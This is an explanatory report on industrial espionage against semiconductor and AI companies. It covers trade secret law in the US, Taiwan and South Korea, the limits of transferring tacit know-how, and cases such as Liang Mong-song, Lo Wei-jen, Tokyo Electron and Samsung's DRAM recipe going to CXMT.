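# Industrial espionage against chip and AI firms, and how far it transfers know-how

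## What chip makers and AI developers keep secret

Industrial espionage means obtaining a company's trade secrets unlawfully, for a competitor or a state. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has value because outsiders lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Employees, suppliers, rival firms and hackers have taken such information from semiconductor and AI companies, and governments worry that these thefts spread the ability to make advanced chips and AI models to other countries. How much of that ability a theft can transfer depends first on what there is to take. A chip design is a set of files, but the machine that prints the chip's finest parts is about the size of a bus, and much of what its operators know about keeping it properly adjusted isn't recorded in any file.

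The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC has 670,000 entries in the trade secret register it opened in 2013 (TSMC, 2026). It has given its internal award for outstanding entries to only 3,858 of them, so the total probably reflects diligent recording more than the value of the secrets. TSMC could patent more of this material, which would protect each invention for twenty years, but patent offices publish the inventions and rivals can then imitate them. According to TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, this is why TSMC relies mainly on secrecy.

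### From a design to a working chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wiring between them. Engineers first decide what the chip must do, what it can cost and how much power it can use. They then lay out the circuit with specialised software, because there are too many transistors to place by hand. For the standard parts of the layout, they license ready-made blocks, called core IP, from firms such as Arm. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the top three suppliers' share of the design software market at about 70 per cent in 2021. The finished design is easy to copy, but whoever holds the copy still needs a factory to make the chip. Designers follow the rules of one factory's process, so moving to another factory means redoing much of the layout.

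The factory, or fab, builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto the film, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again until copies cover the disc. Other machines etch away exposed material, deposit new material, or drive charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Each layer has to line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, which are then packaged and tested.

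CSIS says making a chip takes more than 500 stages over four to six months, while ASML refers to hundreds of steps in one place and thousands in another, presumably because the count depends on what is considered a step. The fab has to record the steps in order, with the materials and machine settings for each, in a document called the process recipe. The recipe is text and numbers, so it is as easy to copy as a design, but its settings are specific to particular machines and chemicals, and it can't be used to make chips without them.

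Even with the right recipe and the right machines, a new process turns out a lot of scrap. The share of chips that work is the yield, and some arithmetic shows why it is hard to raise. Suppose that a chip goes through 500 steps and that each step, independently of the others, ruins one chip in a hundred. The share that survives is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

which is less than 1 per cent. If each step ruins one chip in a thousand, 61 per cent survive, and at one in ten thousand, 95 per cent. Real defects do not fall so evenly (and a large chip, such as an AI processor, offers more area for one to land on), but engineers do spend months hunting for losses of about this size, one machine and one setting at a time. TSMC began mass production of its "2 nm" process in the last quarter of 2025; the name labels a generation of technology and no longer measures anything on the chip. According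 to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), the company says that yield is rising faster than it did on the 3 nm process before it, although the new transistor is more complex. SemiWiki, an industry site, credits TSMC's yield gains to experience built up over several generations of chips. A firm that skipped those generations would not have that experience, whatever documents it held.

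### The firms that share the work

Almost no company does all of this. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no fabs. Foundries, of which TSMC is the largest, make chips to other companies' designs. Intel and Samsung do both. The three big makers of memory chips are Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Memory makers design their own chips and generally make them too. Much of their competition is over the manufacturing process, because a memory chip repeats one small cell billions of times.

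Fabs buy their machines from equipment makers. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features. For larger features, fabs use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that deposit, etch and clean. A thief can copy a machine's drawings and control software, but he still has to build the machine or find suppliers who can. No single document could contain all the knowledge behind ASML's machines. Silicon Canals, a European technology publication, describes the company's lead as resting on thousands of interdependent technologies from Europe, the United States and Asia, which ASML makes work together as one machine.

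CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, ranked design, fabrication and manufacturing equipment as the most valuable and technically complex parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Fabrication also requires heavy investment. TSMC estimated the cost of a 3 nm fab at more than $20 billion.

This division of labour forces companies to share secrets. Nvidia has to give its designs to TSMC, and TSMC has to let its suppliers' engineers work on the machines in its fabs, because the equipment needs constant troubleshooting, software updates and spare parts. Lam Research, an American equipment maker, earned more than $2 billion from servicing in 2021, according to CSIS. A supplier's employee may therefore be able to learn a good deal about a chip maker's process without working for the chip maker.

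### What gives an AI developer its lead

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called model weights. The developer sets these by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them while processing a huge body of data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, names computing power, data and algorithms as the three key inputs. The inventory below also includes the software that drives the hardware, the trained weights and the people who do the work.

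| Part of the lead | Form | Size | Is a copy usable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Machines | Whole data centres | Nobody can copy it like a file; a buyer or renter can use it |
| Software that runs the hardware | Code | Up to tens of thousands of lines for a training pipeline | Only on suitable machines, often after adaptation |
| Training data | Files | 800 gigabytes for The Pile, a public text collection from 2020 | No: it takes training to turn data into a model |
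| Algorithmic secrets | An idea in someone's head, a document or code | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines | No: they need computing power, data and engineers |
| Model weights | Files | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each | Yes, given ordinary supporting software and enough chips to run them |
| Staff | Skill | From one researcher to whole teams | Nobody can copy it; a rival can hire the people |

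Of the secrets in the table, weights and algorithmic secrets matter most for espionage. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model can run and adapt it straight away without doing their own research, but they have only that one model, which becomes outdated. An algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method for getting a better model from the same computing power, doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made any language model it was able to train much more useful.

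About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Over a year, that compounds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly three. A developer one year behind on methods alone would therefore need about three times as many chips to get the same result. This is an average across the whole field, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not estimate what a particular theft would be worth. A method can stay valuable for weeks or for years, until a competitor discovers it independently.

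How valuable a method is has little to do with how hard it is to steal. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Google researchers published that mechanism openly in 2017, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that such insights increasingly remain unpublished for commercial reasons. OpenAI did not disclose the size or architecture of GPT-4, its 2023 model, yet the programmer George Hotz described on a podcast how it divides work among specialised sub-networks. A guest in ChinaTalk's *What It Takes to Compete in AI* said such leaks happen because "people talk".

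### Codified and tacit knowledge

Know-how is the knowledge a company needs to make something work, and it comes in two forms. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as process recipes, drawings and code. Tacit knowledge is what they gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A single task usually involves both. An etching recipe may specify a gas, a pressure and a time to the second, but the engineer who runs it also knows from experience which small drifts in the readings will spoil the wafers and which to ignore.

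When TSMC expanded to Arizona, secrecy was no obstacle, because the company owned every document about its own processes and wanted the transfer to succeed. It still brought hundreds of American recruits to its plant in Tainan, from April 2021, for 12 to 18 months of training before the Arizona fab opened, as AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) reports. Many were new graduates, and some of that time must have gone on things that any beginner has to learn. But experienced people had to move as well. CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* argued that TSMC engineers pass on their tacit know-how best through on-the-job training and mentoring, and expected the company to send many of them to any American fab. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023), a commentary on press coverage of the move,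 also concluded that documents alone work poorly and that people need to watch one another solve problems. They can do this in few places, since 87 per cent of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, by the count in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*.

In AI, the clearest case comes from an open project, Tülu 3, a set of models and training methods from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It covers post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The team worked on it from mid-July 2024 until its release on 21 November. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an insider's account, explains that the team spent little of that time catching up on internal know-how because it was building on its own recipes for Tülu 2 and 2.5. A newcomer with the same code would have had to catch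 up, but nobody ran the comparison, so the account cannot show how long that would take.

Tacit knowledge is hard to steal as a file, which gives firms some protection, but employees take it with them when they leave. A training recipe can exist at once as code, internal documents and its developers' understanding, and a rival can try to obtain any of these.

### Why states care

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the controls aim to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers companies that rent restricted chips in other countries'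 data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

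Controls like these raise the value of know-how, because a company that cannot buy the best machine has to build a substitute or get more out of older equipment. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Chinese analysts expect tighter controls to have a similar effect and think demand for affordable AI services could speed the shift to domestic chips. The MATCH Act would add to the pressure because it also covers support for machines that Chinese fabs already own. If it passes, those fabs will have to learn to do the maintenance that ASML's engineers now do for them. The Dutch government was resisting the bill in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026).

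## What counts as industrial espionage, and what does not

A Chinese fab that loses access to a machine or its servicing can seek the missing know-how in several ways, most of them legal. It can hire engineers, take apart a product, buy a licence or read journals. Industrial espionage covers only the unlawful ways. Whether a transfer counts as espionage depends on whether the information was a trade secret and how the recipient got it, and the law is fairly exact about both.

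### What makes information a trade secret

Section 1839 of the US criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets out the federal definition of a trade secret. It can be any type of business, scientific or engineering information, such as a formula, a prototype or a piece of code, whether or not anyone has written it down. But the information must be secret, its secrecy must give it economic value, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it.

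Since Congress changed the definition in 2016, information counts as secret only if it isn't generally known to other people who could profit from it. Before that, the test was more or less whether the public knew it. An etching trick that every process engineer in the industry knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if almost nobody else has heard of it. Neither is anything a rival could readily find out by proper means. The information's economic value can be potential, so research that is years from production qualifies. A record of failed experiments presumably does too, since it would save a competitor from repeating them.

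The owner is responsible for taking the reasonable measures. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a Taiwanese legal scholar's article on two TSMC cases, uses press reports to describe the company's precautions. TSMC limits access by rank and by need to know. Its systems log who opened what, when, from which device and for how long, and they alert security staff to odd patterns, such as someone turning pages at a suspiciously regular pace. A company that left the same files open to all its staff and visitors could lose legal protection for them, however valuable they were.

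Engineers who leave without any files still take what they remember, which is harder to classify. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they pass the same tests, but personal skills are treated separately. The legal distinction is therefore close to the one between codified and tacit knowledge, and skill is the part of a company's know-how that trade secret law protects least. An etch time that an engineer remembers to the second can be a secret, but a sense of which drifts in the readings will spoil the wafers is probably skill, which the engineer may take anywhere.

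The legal term for the wrong is misappropriation. People commit it if they acquire a secret that they know, or have reason to know, was obtained by improper means. They also commit it if they disclose or use a secret without consent after getting it improperly or under a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception, electronic espionage and inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. An employee who reads a process recipe at work has acquired it properly, but misappropriates it by passing it to the next employer. The new employer is liable too if it uses the recipe and had reason to know where it came from.

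### Theft and economic espionage in US law

Since 2016, owners of trade secrets have been able to sue over misappropriation in federal court. Prosecutors bring criminal cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offences. Both cover stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without authorisation, and knowingly receiving it. They differ mainly in whom the thief intends to benefit. The terms below follow the US Code as published on govinfo, except for the individual fine for ordinary theft, which comes from Doyle's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014), a summary for Congress.

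| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, and the benefit must be economic | A foreign government, its agent or a body it controls; any benefit will do |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
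| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

In economic espionage cases, a company can count as an arm of a foreign government if that government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages it. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew or intended that the company would benefit.

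Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as a completed theft. A conviction under either section does not necessarily mean that a competitor received the secret or that anyone used it to make chips. Fines for organisations are more closely tied to what the theft saved them, because a court may base the fines on three times the secret's value, including the research and design costs that the organisation avoided.

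The Act applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if some act furthering the offence took place in the United States. An engineer in Taiwan who steals from a Taiwanese fab for a Chinese one may meet neither condition, in which case only Taiwan can prosecute.

Suspects who stay abroad may never face an American court, but the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law on 5 January 2023, gives the president another way to reach them. According to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the Act requires sanctions on foreign persons who the president determines knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed, or be likely to contribute, to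 a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. For a company, the president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions, which include freezing its property, banning American investment in it and cutting it off from US banks. An individual faces a property freeze and a visa ban. The Act also covers those who gave significant support to the theft, and the chief executives and board members of the companies involved.

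The Act allows sanctions without a conviction, even against a company that knowingly benefited from a theft someone else committed. This makes the Act easier to use, but a sanctions designation is therefore weaker evidence of theft than a guilty verdict.

The State Department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, in a case that did not involve chips. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, had pleaded guilty to selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, and a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The department put sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Act's Senate sponsors had made clear that China was a primary target.

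### Taiwan's and South Korea's laws on key technology

Taiwan defines a trade secret in nearly the same way as the United States. It too passed a trade secrets law in 1996, but for years that law only let owners sue. The legislature added criminal penalties in 2013. In 2022 it amended the National Security Act to protect "national core key technologies", and by 章's account there are now four levels of offence:

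1. ordinary theft of a trade secret;
2. theft with the intention of using the secret abroad, which includes mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau;
3. theft with the same intention, where the secret concerns a national core key technology;
4. theft of such a secret on behalf of a foreign state, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force, or of an organisation that one of them set up or substantially controls.

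Only the fourth offense is called economic espionage, but the third makes it a national security crime to take TSMC's most advanced process to a private company abroad, even if no government is involved. American law would treat a comparable theft as ordinary trade secret theft. Taiwan's first list of core technologies, from December 2023, includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment.

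Prosecutors need a complaint from the owner to pursue ordinary theft, but not the graver offences. Taiwanese companies have asked for years for the same say over those, so that they could forgive minor participants who help to catch the organiser. The government has refused because it considers the national interest also at stake. In April 2026, a court convicted people under the 2022 amendments for the first time, in a case involving Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). 章 points out that the lawmakers had China in mind, but the two best-known cases of 2025 concerned a Japanese supplier and an American competitor.

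South Korea has a separate statute, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The government designates national core technologies, some of them in memory chips, and a company that holds one generally has to get approval or notify the government before exporting it. Besides punishing theft, the law can therefore hold up a sale or licence that the owner wants to make.

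### Lawful ways to get a rival's know-how

Hiring is probably the most important lawful way to gain a rival's know-how, because tacit knowledge moves with the person. A company commits no offence merely by hiring a rival's engineer. Employers try to slow such moves with non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. For ordinary employees, Taiwanese law limits these agreements to two years, allows them only for people with access to trade secrets, and requires the old employer to pay at least half the person's former monthly wage.

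章 describes the case of a TSMC purchasing manager who left in July 2016 under an 18-month non-compete agreement. TSMC paid the compensation in advance. Five months later, the manager became vice president for purchasing at two memory chip companies of China's Tsinghua Unigroup. TSMC sued for the return of its money and for damages, and the court held that the agreement was valid. Because this was a breach of contract, TSMC didn't have to show that the manager had passed on any secrets.

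Reverse engineering starts with a product that anyone can buy. Engineers strip a chip layer by layer, photograph the wiring and reconstruct the circuit. They can recover much of the design this way, but a finished layer doesn't reveal the exact gas, pressure and time that went into making it, so most of the process recipe stays hidden. (Lawyers and AI companies disagree about whether distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is closer to this or to theft.)

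In a licence or joint venture, the owner agrees to the transfer, so the partner commits misappropriation only if it goes beyond the agreement. These arrangements can transfer a lot of know-how, because the owner may provide documents and also send engineers to teach the partner. Publishing a technique ends its secrecy, as happened with the transformer's attention mechanism.

Smuggling AI chips is unlawful, but it transfers goods rather than know-how. A data centre's owner can use smuggled chips to train larger models but still can't make the chips.

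### Liang Mong-song

Liang's career shows how much know-how can pass between companies without a proven theft. According to 章, he left TSMC in 2009 after 17 years there, when he was a senior director in research and development. TSMC gave him shares worth NT$46 million in return for a two-year non-compete. He waited until it expired, then joined Samsung as a vice president.

TSMC could no longer rely on the non-compete, so it turned to inevitable disclosure, a doctrine from American case law. According to this doctrine, some employees, however honest, can't do similar work for a competitor without using their old employer's secrets. 章 gives the example of an engineer whose new team is about to repeat a mistake that nearly ruined the old company. Any decent colleague would warn them, and the warning would reveal what the old employer had learned from the mistake. The court accepted the argument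 and barred Liang from working for Samsung until 31 December 2015. As of January 2026, no other Taiwanese court had issued such an order.

Liang undoubtedly knew trade secrets, but an order based on inevitable disclosure addresses the risk that he would reveal them and doesn't establish that Samsung received any particular secret. An American judge could not have issued the same order under the federal statute, which bars injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job. A judge may place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

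In 2017, almost two years after the court's ban expired, Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Any secrets he remembered from TSMC were at least eight years old, although some settings may well have kept their value. Calling the move theft would require evidence that he disclosed or used a particular secret, and taking the job is not enough. SMIC may have gained more from his experience of bringing new processes into production, which he was free to use.

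### Lo Wei-jen

Lo Wei-jen's case is harder to classify. Lo spent 18 years at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004, where he helped bring its 5, 3 and 2 nm processes into mass production. In March 2024 TSMC moved him to a strategy post with no authority over research. According to the company's account, relayed by 章, he kept asking research teams for meetings and for material about processes still in development. When he retired in July 2025, he told TSMC's general counsel that he was going to an academic institution. In October he joined Intel as executive vice president.

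TSMC sued him in November. The company alleged that he accessed sensitive information about 2 nm and a later process, A14, before he retired, according to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025). Intel denied any wrongdoing. In a statement carried by LexisNexis, it called the movement of talent "a common and healthy part of our industry".

Few would dispute that the details of TSMC's 2 nm process are secret and valuable. Lo seems to have received the information through his job, so the case depends on what he kept and what he did with it. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced-Node Materials Reportedly Found at Lo's Residence Amid Controversial Intel Hire* (2025), citing industry sources in the *Liberty Times*, reports that investigators searched his home in late November, seized several boxes and found a substantial amount of confidential material.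 In Taiwan, it is an offence to keep a trade secret after the owner has told you to destroy it, so the material would matter even if Intel never saw it. TSMC itself alleged only a "high likelihood" of disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025).

The contract claim against Lo is easier, since nobody denies that he works for Intel. 章 expects TSMC to do better with that claim and thinks it could also get an order like the one against Liang. On 23 February 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court allowed TSMC to freeze up to NT$750 million of Lo's assets if it put up NT$250 million as security. The amounts appear in a later order on the form of that security, 智慧財產及商業法院's *115年度民聲字第12號* (2026). The freeze protects a possible award of damages and is not a ruling on whether Lo took secrets.

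Prosecutors had opened a formal investigation by March 2026. *Former TSMC executive investigated over alleged leak of advanced chip technology* (The Mainstream, 2026) reports that they asked the Hsinchu Science Park Bureau to help confirm facts about the sub-2 nm technology. The request was presumably meant to settle whether the National Security Act applies. In July, *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除* (陳 and 陶, 2026) reported that the authorities had suspended an honorary title Lo held at ITRI, Taiwan's industrial research institute. It mentioned TSMC's suit but no indictment.

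章 also raises the possibility that, if Lo did take the 2 nm process to Intel and use it there, he might have committed economic espionage under Taiwanese law, because the US government owns about 10 per cent of the company. That argument seems weak. The offence requires acting for a foreign state or a body that it set up or substantially controls, and a 10 per cent stake is little evidence of control. But prosecutors wouldn't need to prove economic espionage if they could show that Lo took the secrets intending to use them abroad, because the third level of offence would then be enough.

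### The servers that allegedly went to China

Politicians often describe smuggled AI hardware as stolen technology. On 8 December 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed new charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, both formerly of the American server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors had first charged Liaw and Chang in March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) calls the Nvidia-equipped servers in the case "Super Intelligence Technology" and describes the alleged crime as a conspiracy to break export control law.

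Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that they also allege dummy servers were used to pass American inspections after the real ones had shipped. The March charges alone concerned servers worth about $2.5 billion. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Shao and Chang are fugitives, and a broker pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export control law.

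Each of the three men faces counts of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. None of the counts concerns a trade secret. The allegations include a lot of deception, which is an improper means of getting a secret, but the men allegedly used it to get servers out of the country. Super Micro was selling the servers, and the buyers had to conceal only the destination. Engineers in China could take a server apart and study it, as they could a chip bought legally.

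Prosecutors in Taiwan made a similar choice of charges in August 2026, when they indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The charges included forgery and breach of trust (何, 2026, *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*). The defendants allegedly claimed that 130 servers were going into a Taiwanese data centre. Seventy-four reached customers in China, and Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56.

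### What a measure against theft can't reach

Longer sentences for theft and closer monitoring of TSMC's files would not have kept Liang from joining SMIC or stopped any of the servers. An estimate of know-how lost to espionage will also be too high if it counts every engineer who changes employer. A government that wants to slow the lawful channels needs other tools, and these restrict people who have stolen nothing. Taiwan's constitution protects the right to work, which is one reason its courts and legislature have kept non-competes short and made employers pay for them.

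Taiwan restricts recruitment by Chinese companies. In November 2026, Taipei prosecutors indicted a vice president of Jiangsu MacMic, a Chinese chip company, his wife, and a firm named Yaoxun. The broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *助中企非法設分公司！挖角半導體供應鏈人才 北檢起訴耀迅公司、負責人* that Yaoxun had allegedly operated as an unlicensed branch of the Chinese company for 16 years and poached Taiwanese semiconductor staff. The prosecutors relied on the law that governs relations with mainland China, so they didn't need to show that any recruit had brought a trade secret. An American or Japanese company with a licensed office could probably have hired the same engineers legally.

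## Documented thefts from chip makers and their suppliers

In most of the cases below, unlike the Yaoxun case, prosecutors or plaintiffs had to show that somebody had taken a trade secret, and they usually did so by finding the files. Employees and former employees took most of the material that courts have traced. In two older disputes, the defendant was a rival company that insiders had founded or joined, and in a few cases hackers broke in. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order. Criminal courts have convicted employees and civil juries have ruled against rival companies, but almost everything known about the hackers comes from security firms and journalists.

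### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential technical information. According to the prosecutors' account in the Taipei Times (2026), the information included trade secrets about the etching equipment used in 2 nm production. The court found that Chen photographed and copied the material and passed it on.

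Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to buy more of its etching machines for the 2 nm process. A chip maker chooses a machine for each step largely by trying it on its own wafers, so a supplier that already knows the conditions can tune its machine before the trial. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the secrets taken from TSMC in this way, to evaluate and improve its equipment.

TSMC discovered the leak by investigating irregularities it had noticed, and reported the case on 8 July 2025. Investigators carried out searches between 25 and 28 July, and prosecutors indicted Chen, Wu and Ko in August. Investigators then found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, including manufacturing technology for chips below 14 nm and details of the related equipment and chemicals. In January 2026 prosecutors brought further charges against Chen and Tokyo Electron Taiwan. They also charged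 another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, and accused Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, of destroying evidence.

On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Lu received a suspended sentence of ten months. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, the Taipei Times reported the next day. Wu and Ko had not appealed, so all four prison terms are final. Lu's appeal was still pending at that point.

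The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. Prosecutors had originally asked for NT$120 million. The company can avoid the fine by paying NT$100 million to TSMC, the victim, and NT$50 million to the treasury.

The fine was for failing to supervise Chen, and the court did not find that anyone had ordered him to steal. The presiding judge, Chang Ming-huang, said Chen's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", Newsday reported. Tokyo Electron accepted the ruling but stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. That is plausible, because the company had a lot to lose. Mochizuki and Wu (2025) report in *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan’s Tokyo Electron on hot seat* that industry veterans saw no clear reason for it to risk its relationship with TSMC. Customers already show Tokyo Electron their technology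 plans for the next ten years so that it can develop the right machines. A salesman with targets to meet may have weighed the risk differently. However, the files ended up in the company's own storage, which suggests at least that nobody there was looking for them.

Nobody has shown that the secrets went any further. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of 2 nm technology reaching third parties. The secrets could also have spread indirectly, through equipment. If TSMC's data had helped to improve an etching machine, every other buyer of that model might have gained a little without seeing a TSMC document. About 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales come from China, although export controls keep some of its most advanced equipment out of the country. There is no public evidence that the secrets spread through equipment, and it would be very hard to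 detect if they had.

### Samsung's process recipe and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors say a competitor used Samsung's secrets to make DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is working on. In February 2016 Samsung became the first company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM, a label that covers its 18 nm process. Developing the technology had taken five years and 1.6 trillion won, according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). The South Korean government had designated it a national core technology.

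ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a DRAM maker in the Chinese city of Hefei, was a new company in 2016. Prosecutors say it obtained the recipe for Samsung's 18 nm process that September, seven months after Samsung started mass production, by recruiting one of Samsung's key researchers. The recipe lists about 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. According to the investigation and court testimony described in *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026), the researcher copied the key information by hand into a 12-page notebook just before changing jobs and walked out with it.

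Fitting 600 steps into twelve pages would mean 50 steps per page, so the notebook probably held settings in shorthand, or only the steps that were hardest to guess. An experienced process engineer could have filled in much of the rest. Copying by hand also leaves no download or print job for a security system to detect. At most, the system would record that an authorized user had viewed the recipe.

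#### Jeon

The courts have handled several of the people involved in separate cases. Jeon, whom the courts identify only by his surname, worked at Samsung for 28 years and joined CXMT in August 2016. He was one of ten people prosecutors indicted in 2025. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years for conspiring to leak a national core technology. CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won (nearly $2 million) over six years, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). CXMT did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

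On 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced Jeon's sentence to five years. It did so because he had gathered information on equipment investment but had not worked directly on development, and because he was helping the courts by testifying in other CXMT cases (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Jeon argued that he couldn't have leaked the 18 nm process because he didn't understand it. His experience at Samsung had ended at 40 nm. But soon after joining CXMT, he and a former Samsung colleague had presented the investment plan for an 18 nm process, the "Hefei project", to its executives. The colleague was sentenced to six years in prison. The High Court evidently accepted that Jeon's part was smaller, but it still convicted him. A new fab needs people who know what to buy and whom to hire, and they can conspire to obtain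 a process recipe without understanding it.

Prosecutors also pointed out that CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, the stage that drives charged atoms into the silicon. They asked Jeon whether the 79 extra steps had led him to conclude that Samsung's technology had leaked, and he said he had only suspected it. The increase alone is weak evidence, because recipes also grow when engineers fix problems, and a good implantation specialist would be expected to add steps. It would be much stronger evidence if the new steps had the same settings as Samsung's. Jeon did admit that his colleague had told staff to take special care over the security of the new version.

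He also confirmed that CXMT told its Korean staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and that anyone arrested or barred from leaving the country was to send four hearts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. These instructions suggest that the company knew its recruits were at legal risk, though they would have faced some risk even if they had brought nothing with them, since Samsung watches for departing engineers.

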